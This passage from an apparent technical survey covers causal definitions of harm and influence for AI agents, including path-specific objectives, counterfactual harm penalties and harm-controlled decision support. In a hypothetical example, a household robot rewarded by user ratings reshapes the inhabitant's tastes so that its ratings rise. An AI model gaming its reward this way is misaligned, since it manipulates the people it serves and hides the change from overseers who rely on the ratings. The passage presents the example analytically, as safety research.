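| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, end |
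| Barge | person falls into the river, reward 0 | – |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under this scoring, pushing the person does not clear the short path, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. Its average reward was 1.43. They regard this flexibility as an advantage in many cases. But the objective removes every incentive to change the person's position, including any incentive to pull them out of the water.

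Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment simulated a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumed that users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and that those who clicked visited more often. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as acceptable to influence. They estimated how interests would develop by default in three ways: by simulating random recommendations, by assuming a fixed rule of gradual change, and by holding interests at their starting values. All three methods slowed the drift in users' interests, while loyalty changed about as much as before. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time.

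Interests still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. The method removes the *incentive* to change people, but accurate recommendations show people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that is enough to change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, *stability*, which requires the delicate state to withstand actions that are not aimed at it. They offer no way to prove that a state is stable, and a person's tastes may well be unstable. The calculation in step 2 is also difficult, because experiments can't determine these path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions.

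Protected variables would be far too narrow as a general test of relevance. They would miss the granting of a mortgage, which does not normally work by changing the applicant's opinions, and the use of a satellite's thrusters, which does not change the viewers' tastes. They would also miss silent charging, unless the robot gained something by affecting the inhabitant's mind. But the criterion adds a prohibition that the other tests lack, because influencing someone's opinions as a means to an end can be wrong even if the person ends up with more utility and more options.

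### If the agent moves the yardstick

Suppose the robot does gain something through the inhabitant's mind, because its designer rewards it with the inhabitant's daily rating of dinner. It has a reliable forecast and can follow either of two routines:

- It charges and gives a warning every day, so the inhabitant always eats early. After a few months they have grown to like this. An early dinner is now worth 1 to them, and an evening dinner only 0.7.
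- It waits every day and gives a warning only before dull afternoons. The inhabitant's tastes stay as they were, with 0.8 for an early dinner and 1 for one in the evening.

| Tastes used to judge the routine | Charge and warn daily | Wait, warn before dull afternoons |
|---|---|---|
| The original tastes | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| The acquired tastes | 1 | 0.76 |
| Those the routine leaves the person with | 1 | 0.96 |

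The ratings eventually follow the last row, so a patient robot charges every day and changes what the inhabitant likes. This makes the inhabitant 0.16 worse off by their original tastes and 0.24 better off by their acquired tastes, and both figures are correct expected utilities. The utility test shows that the routine is relevant, because the two columns differ in every row, but it doesn't show whether the change is for the better.

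Using the original tastes stops the robot from gaining by altering them, but it also ignores changes the robot didn't cause. If the inhabitant has a baby and now needs to eat early, a robot with a fixed record of old tastes will go on favouring the evening. Farquhar and colleagues' simulated default avoids this, because the baby would have arrived whatever the robot did. The result then depends on the default. The robot waits if the default is the waiting routine, but if the default is what the robot has done for years, and it has charged every day, the acquired tastes count as natural and the robot goes on charging.

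A robot could follow a rule of acting only when a change is an improvement by both the original and the acquired tastes. In this case the tastes conflict, so the rule gives no guidance. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment for people with changing preferences, and concluded that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

Heitzig and Potham avoid the choice with a measure of power that counts many possible goals, regardless of which one the person has. The measure therefore stays the same if only the person's tastes change, and not their abilities, so a robot that maximised it would have no reason to avoid causing such a change.

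The conflict between ratings and longer-term interests also arises outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, warns that systems optimised for short-term user satisfaction may inadvertently undermine people's long-term empowerment. An inspector who relied on the household robot's ratings would miss the change in what the inhabitant wants, because the inhabitant is now content to eat early. To detect it, the inspector needs a record of what the inhabitant wanted before the robot arrived and an estimate of what they would want now if it had never arrived.

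## Harm and benefit

An effect can help or hurt someone, and moral and legal rules treat the two differently. Doctors learn to put avoiding harm first, and someone who sues for negligence has to show that significant harm occurred. An inspector who wants to know whether the robot harmed the inhabitant therefore needs a definition of harm.

The most widely accepted definition of harm and benefit in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*. An action harms a person if they would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) translated this account into a formula for causal models and studied what happens when an agent tries to keep harm low.

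### A formula for harm

Harm, like any other effect, needs a baseline. Richens and colleagues call it the *default action*, written ā, and let the modeller choose it to suit the question. It might be a placebo for judging a medicine, or standard care for judging a careless doctor.

Let a be the action the agent took, x the circumstances that the action could not affect, y the outcome and U the person's utility. The harm is

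h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* Pr(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{ 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) }

Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced in the same case, and y* ranges over its possible values. The "max" leaves out cases where the default outcome would have been no better. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit, b.

Suppose the default is silent waiting, and the robot charged silently and there was no dinner. Waiting would have led to a dinner with probability 0.6, as calculated earlier, so the harm is 0.6 × (1 − 0) = 0.6. If there was a dinner, the harm is 0. Before the robot acts, an engineer can average over both outcomes to get the expected harm of silent charging, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

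The same figures follow from comparing utilities under each sky:

| Compared with silent waiting | Sunny (0.5) | Mixed (0.3) | Dull (0.2) | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, stay silent | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Charge, warn | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Wait, warn | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first theorem of Richens and colleagues connects the last two columns with expected utility:

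E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

The equation holds because the difference in utility in each case is a gain, a loss or zero, and the formulas for b and h separate the gains from the losses. Both sides are 0 for "charge and warn" and −0.3 for silent charging.

The measured harm of a failure to warn also depends on the choice of default. Suppose the robot has always sent a warning when it charged, and the inspector makes that the default. Silent charging then leaves the inhabitant 0.8 worse off on mixed and dull afternoons and 0.2 better off on sunny ones, so its expected harm is 0.4 and its expected benefit is 0.1. Richens and colleagues treat medical omissions the same way. If a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, the default is no treatment, so the passer-by has failed to benefit the patient but has not harmed them. The default for a doctor is the treatment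 that guidelines require, so omitting it can be a harm.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues motivate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee.

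Their causal model gives each patient three independent traits. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Everything else follows from these shares:

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
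| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Both therefore raise expected utility by 0.3. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it, but they cite no data for this.

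### Penalising harm

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments, since it accepts any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues define a *harm-penalised utility*:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. An agent with λ = 1 requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm. It assigns an expected value of 0.8 to treatment 1 and 0.7 to treatment 2.

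In the household, any positive λ breaks the tie between silent waiting and "charge and warn" in favour of silent waiting. This result depends on the default. If the default were "charge and warn", silent waiting would have a harm of 0.16, from the dull afternoons, and the robot would keep charging and warning. A harm-averse agent tends to favour whatever its designer chose as the default. Better information can avoid this conflict. A robot with a perfect forecast can wait every day and warn only on dull afternoons, which keeps the whole benefit of 0.16 and causes no harm.

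Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80.

- An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.
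- An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty. With a small penalty it prefers a larger investment, and with a large one it cancels. It treats the ups and downs of the market as something to avoid, even though it did not cause them.
- An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's untouched investment as the default, makes the clever trade if λ is above about 12.

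The third assistant still multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is lower. Its expected harm is about $158 and its expected gain is $1,900, so a moderate penalty for harm does not outweigh the gain. An assistant can therefore be harm-averse and still expose Alice to a loss she might find intolerable.

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model fitted to randomised trials. The utility is the reduction in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero. The average effect is greatest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Just below 19.3 mg, raising the dose improves the average effect slightly but greatly increases expected harm. A lower dose can therefore cut expected harm by 50% while reducing the average effect by only 0.2%, or cut it by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

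Those percentages are relative, and the harm was probably small to begin with, since a penalty of 100 moved the best dose by only 2 mg. "Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, and the utility does not include side effects. The calculation also assumes that the same random terms determine a patient's response at every dose, and the average results of trials cannot confirm this.

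### Objectives without counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues prove that a score defined without counterfactuals, such as a doctor's rating that is low for deaths after treatment 2, cannot reliably discourage harm in every setting. They call an objective *factual* if it is the average of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Expected utility, the usual rewards of reinforcement learning and learned models of human feedback all have this form. An action is *strictly harmful* if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

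For every factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes come about after which maximising that objective can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent is retrained in the changed environment. This result assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the outcome matters to the person, in the sense that no action has a worst outcome at least as good as another action's best outcome.

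The two treatments show why. In the original model, the 20 patients in 100 whom treatment 1 fails would have died anyway. In a hypothetical second environment, they would all have recovered untreated, while treatment 2 works as before. Treatment 1 still saves 80 in 100, but its harm rises from 0 to 0.2, making it more harmful than treatment 2, whose harm is 0.1. Under a factual objective, each treatment's score is the same in both environments, because the same proportion of patients recover. An objective that favours treatment 1 is therefore harmful in the second environment, and one that favours treatment 2 is harmful in the first.

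The proof assumes that the agent cannot simply take the default. An agent that always takes the default causes no harm by definition, but it also brings no benefit. The theorem shows that a bad environment exists, but not how likely an agent is to encounter one. The dose model gives a fairly ordinary example. A program that penalises variance chooses a low dose and so does little harm at first. If untreated patients then start to vary more than treated ones, the program chooses a dose that is less effective on average and more harmful than the dose that maximises the average effect.

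By contrast, an agent that knows the causal model and maximises harm-penalised utility never takes strictly harmful actions in any environment. The theorem shows that an agent needs this knowledge to avoid harm reliably, but not how the agent could obtain it. In the treatment example, no trial of the treatments could reveal which environment the agent was in, because both produce identical recovery rates.

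### Preemption and actual causes

The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that the counterfactual comparative account faces fatal counterexamples, and called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that people should replace. One of the two most serious problems he raised is *preemption*, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result.

Suppose that, on a mixed afternoon in the household, the energy manager will start the washing machine at one o'clock if the battery still has its reserve. The robot silently charges at noon and uses up the reserve, so the machine stays off and the inhabitant goes without dinner. If the robot had waited, the wash would have used up the reserve and the inhabitant would still have had no dinner. By the formula above, the robot's charging caused a harm of 0, even though it emptied the battery.

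Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from *actual causation*, the relation between a particular event and a particular result that it brought about. They use a definition by Joseph Halpern, which changes the action in the model but may hold other variables at the values they actually had. They also give the person a *default utility* d, which is roughly the level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

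- The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- For some alternative action, the choice of the actual action over that alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

For the robot, let d be 1, the utility of a dinner in the evening. The actual utility is 0, so the first condition holds. The second also holds, because dinner would have taken place if the robot had waited with the washing machine off, as it actually was. The charging therefore caused the missed dinner and harmed the inhabitant.

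Richens and colleagues reach the same result with a path-specific version of their formula. They block the arrow from the robot's choice to the washing machine, so the machine stays off in the imagined afternoon as well, and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1. The calculation is the same in both accounts, but Halpern's definition allows any set of variables to be held fixed, while Richens and colleagues expect the modeller to choose the paths.

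Bradley's other problem is to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues solve it with the default utility d. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure and the money are the same, and only d differs.

Their main example concerns a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. Let the utility be 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision, and let d be 1. If the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob, because he would have been uninjured if it had done nothing and the collision had still not occurred.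 *Strict* harm also requires that the alternative would not really have turned out worse. Beckers and colleagues therefore do not count this as strict harm, which gives the manufacturer a justification.

Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved in time. If the model includes this option and he would in fact have swerved in time, the car strictly harmed him. In the formula of Richens and colleagues, the same dispute is over which action is the default. Steering into the fence was a benefit of 0.5 compared with doing nothing, and a harm of 0.5 compared with alerting Bob.

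### Objections on each side

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' formula, an agent who takes the default action can never harm anyone. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. The doctor has accidentally harmed the patient, but the formula gives a harm of 0 if the guideline treatment is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that no action can be harmful compared with itself, and that the default is a point of comparison, which need not be the morally right choice. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug.

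The free choice of paths is a more serious target. Beckers and colleagues complain that it lets a modeller tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues defend the freedom with two stories:

- A thief steals one of Bob's two dollars. This stops a better thief from stealing both.
- A captor is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him, so she shoots him to give him a painless death.

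They judge that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not. But the two stories have the same causal model, in which a moderate loss prevents a greater one, so no formula that uses only the causal model and the utilities can give both answers. They therefore use the path-specific harm for the thief and the total harm for Alice, because she shot to prevent the torture. Beckers and colleagues' account can also separate the stories, but only if the modeller sets a lower default utility for a captive about to be tortured than for a man walking through a market. Both accounts therefore rely on a judgement from outside the causal model.

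Richens and colleagues in turn argue that the rival account counts some harmless choices as harmful. In one case, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Halpern's definition allows a modeller to imagine a rescue attempt while holding fixed what the first sharpshooter actually did, which was not to shoot. The soldier would then survive, so the officer's inaction caused the death and counts as harm, though no choice of the officer's could have saved him. The same step gave a sensible answer for the robot and the washing machine. A modeller who rejects the result for the officer therefore has to explain why it is less acceptable to imagine that the sharpshooter holds his fire than that the washing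 machine stays idle.

A definition of harm based on a default utility also works poorly when a benefit cancels a harm. Suppose Alice steals some of Bob's money and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with what he had before, so if the default is set at that level, the theft counts as harmless. To count it as harm, the modeller would have to set the default above anything Bob had reason to expect. The path-specific formula excludes the theft's effect through the colleague's gift, so it counts the full amount stolen as harm.

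A related dispute concerns how much harm an action does. As Richens and colleagues restate the quantitative version of the rival account, it compares each outcome with the best that any alternative could have achieved in that case. Treatment 1 then harms the patients who die under it but would have survived treatment 2, who are 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the total. Treatment 2 harms the allergic patients who would have survived treatment 1 or no treatment, who are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With a default utility of 1 and a plain average over patients, the two treatments are equally harmful, so the measure misses the distinction that motivated the work. It might still suit a doctor who could see each patient's traits and chose the wrong treatment anyway.

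Finally, checking every alternative and every set of variables quickly becomes infeasible, and it is impossible for a continuous quantity such as a drug dose. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they expect disputes about harm to mostly involve models with few variables.

### Counterfactuals that nobody can observe

Both accounts require knowing what would have happened to the same person under another action. Some statisticians think decisions should not depend on such counterfactuals. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn argued in 2023 against using them to choose treatments for individual patients, and Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud have criticised counterfactual definitions of harm in personalised medicine.

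A trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment 1, treatment 2 or no treatment will show recovery rates of 80%, 80% and 50%, however large it is. These figures don't distinguish treatment 1, which harms nobody, from treatment 2, under which ten in every hundred patients die who would have lived without it. Patients who don't know their own traits have an 80% chance of recovery either way, so they have no selfish reason to prefer treatment 1. An agent that accepted fewer recoveries to reduce counterfactual harm would let more patients die for the sake of a quantity that nobody can measure.

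Doctors often know more than recovery rates, but a count of the deaths caused by allergic reactions would not by itself determine the harm. A hospital could make this count, because an allergic reaction looks different from the disease. It would find 20 deaths in 100 patients, but the harm is only 10 in 100, because half of the allergic patients would have died anyway. To calculate the harm from the count, the hospital would also have to assume that the allergy is independent of the patient's robustness.

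Another reply is that trials limit the harm even if they do not determine it. For outcomes that are either 1 or 0, the harm is the probability that the default would have succeeded and the action fails. This cannot exceed the probability of either event alone:

harm ≤ min{ Pr(Y_ā = 1), Pr(Y_a = 0) }

It also cannot be smaller than the drop in the success rate from the default to the action, since benefit is never negative. This gives the following ranges:

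| Action and default | Least harm | Greatest harm | Harm in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent charging, compared with silent waiting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1, compared with no treatment | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Treatment 2, compared with no treatment | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The robot's range is the same as the one already calculated from the transition probabilities. Its lower end is above 0, so silent charging does harm whatever the causal model. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a causal model could penalise the upper limit instead of the unknown harm, which guarantees that it never exceeds the permitted ratio of harm to benefit. Bounds therefore address the worry that harm is unmeasurable. However, they cannot justify the preference for treatment 1, because this agent would apply the same penalty to both treatments.

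In 2025, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* extended this kind of reasoning to the harm that an AI agent expects its decisions to cause. An observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but not the causal model that guides the agent. If the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision, the observer can calculate limits on the harm that the agent expects.

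The limits in the paper's theorem do not match the paper's definition of harm. They are max{0, E[Y_a] + E[Y_ā] − 1} and min{E[Y_a], E[Y_ā]}, which are limits on how often *both* actions would succeed. For the two treatments, they give a range of 0.3 to 0.5, although the harms are 0 and 0.1. The paper's definition implies the ranges in the table above. An observer who knows that the household robot is grounded can therefore conclude that it expects silent charging to cause a harm between 0.3 and 0.5, but cannot tell where in that range its expectation lies.

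Behaviour reveals even less about fairness. The same paper considers the difference an agent expects between how well a person fares and how well they would have fared in another group. When utility runs from 0 to 1, the possible values of this difference always span a range of width 1, so an observer can never conclude that the agent meant to be unfair, or that it was close to fair.

### Experts misled by a shortlist

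Further assumptions can narrow such a range, sometimes to a single number. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) show this in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* for software that helps experts classify things such as images or medical conditions. The software gives the expert a shortlist of labels, called a *prediction set*, and the expert must choose from it.

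A trained classifier scores every possible label. The shortlist contains the highest-scoring label and every other label that scores at least 1 − t, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expert has no choice when t = 0, because the shortlist has only one label, and gets no help from the shortlist when t = 1, because it contains every label.

Forcing experts to keep to the shortlist can improve their results. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared a strict version of such a system with a lenient one that let people choose other labels. Their 2,751 participants were more accurate with the strict version. But the restriction can also do harm, because if the shortlist omits the correct label, an expert who would have found it alone is certain to get it wrong.

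Straitouri and colleagues define harm as this kind of loss, in which the expert is right alone but would have been wrong with the system. In the usual comparison, which the definition of Richens and colleagues follows, one would observe an expert who uses the system and work out what the same expert would have answered alone. Straitouri and colleagues instead observe the expert alone and work out what they would have answered with the system, so nobody has to deploy a system to discover that it is harmful. Both definitions give the same average over all cases, which is how often an expert is right alone and wrong with the system. Estimating this without deployment therefore depends more on the assumptions that accompany the reversal than on the reversal itself.

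There are two alternative assumptions, both based on the idea that a longer list makes a choice harder:

- *Counterfactual monotonicity* concerns each individual answer. If an expert picks the correct label from some shortlist, the same expert would also have picked it from any shorter one that contains it.
- *Interventional monotonicity* concerns success rates. Experts as a group are right at least as often with a shorter list as with a longer one, provided that both contain the correct label.

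Nobody can check the first, because it compares two answers by the same person to the same question in the same circumstances. The second is weaker, and an experiment can test it by giving different people different lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report that their data support it.

Suppose that people working alone label 77 of 100 images correctly. The system's shortlist omits the correct label for 5 images, including 3 that people got right. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the system causes harm on exactly those 3 images, or 3% of the total, because for the other 74 that people got right, the shortlist includes the correct label and so cannot mislead anyone.

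Under interventional monotonicity, 3% is only the minimum harm. People working alone got 23 images wrong, and the shortlist contains the correct label for 21 of them. Among all images whose correct label is on the shortlist, the system cannot raise the number of errors above 21, but the errors might fall on different images. In the worst case, all 21 would fall on images that people would have labelled correctly alone, and the harm would be 24%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the minimum and maximum is often large in practice.

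They then turn the calculation into a design method. An engineer sets a maximum harm α, collects n answers from people working alone, and calculates the share H of them that the system would have spoiled at each threshold t. Under counterfactual monotonicity, raising t adds labels to the list and can only reduce the harm. The engineer may therefore use any threshold at or above the smallest t for which

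(nH + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the next, unseen case. Even if the system would have spoiled none of the collected answers, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 of them. The guarantee is also an average over possible samples and new cases, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a threshold that breaks the limit.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of people's answers about photographs distorted with noise, with 16 possible labels. The first contains 32,431 answers from 145 people who worked alone, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how accurate they would have been with shortlists. At the highest noise level in the analysis, the simulated people were right 77.1% of the time alone, and the five classifiers were right between 69.1% and 84.6% of the time. The second dataset contains 194,407 answers that the 2,751 participants gave with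 shortlists, and it covers every shortlist that one of the classifiers could produce. In each test, the researchers chose the thresholds using a random tenth of the images and checked them on the rest, and they repeated this 50 times.

The results were similar in both:

- Every system with a threshold below 1 caused some harm.
- The thresholds that the method selected usually kept harm below the limit. They were often more cautious than necessary, and larger samples reduced this.
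- Accuracy and harm were in conflict. With a limit of 1%, the method had to reject the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy.

A hospital that wants the fewest wrong diagnoses might therefore choose a system that misleads some of its doctors in cases they would otherwise have got right. If it insists on less harm, it has to accept more errors overall. The choice resembles the one between the two treatments, except that there the less harmful option had no such drawback.

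The harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity, which no data can confirm. Straitouri and colleagues also count every wrong label as equally bad, although mistaking a tumour for a harmless mole does far more damage than the reverse. They warn that a limit on average harm may hide large differences between groups. A system could keep average harm below 1% while causing most of that harm to patients whose skin colour was rare in its classifier's training data.
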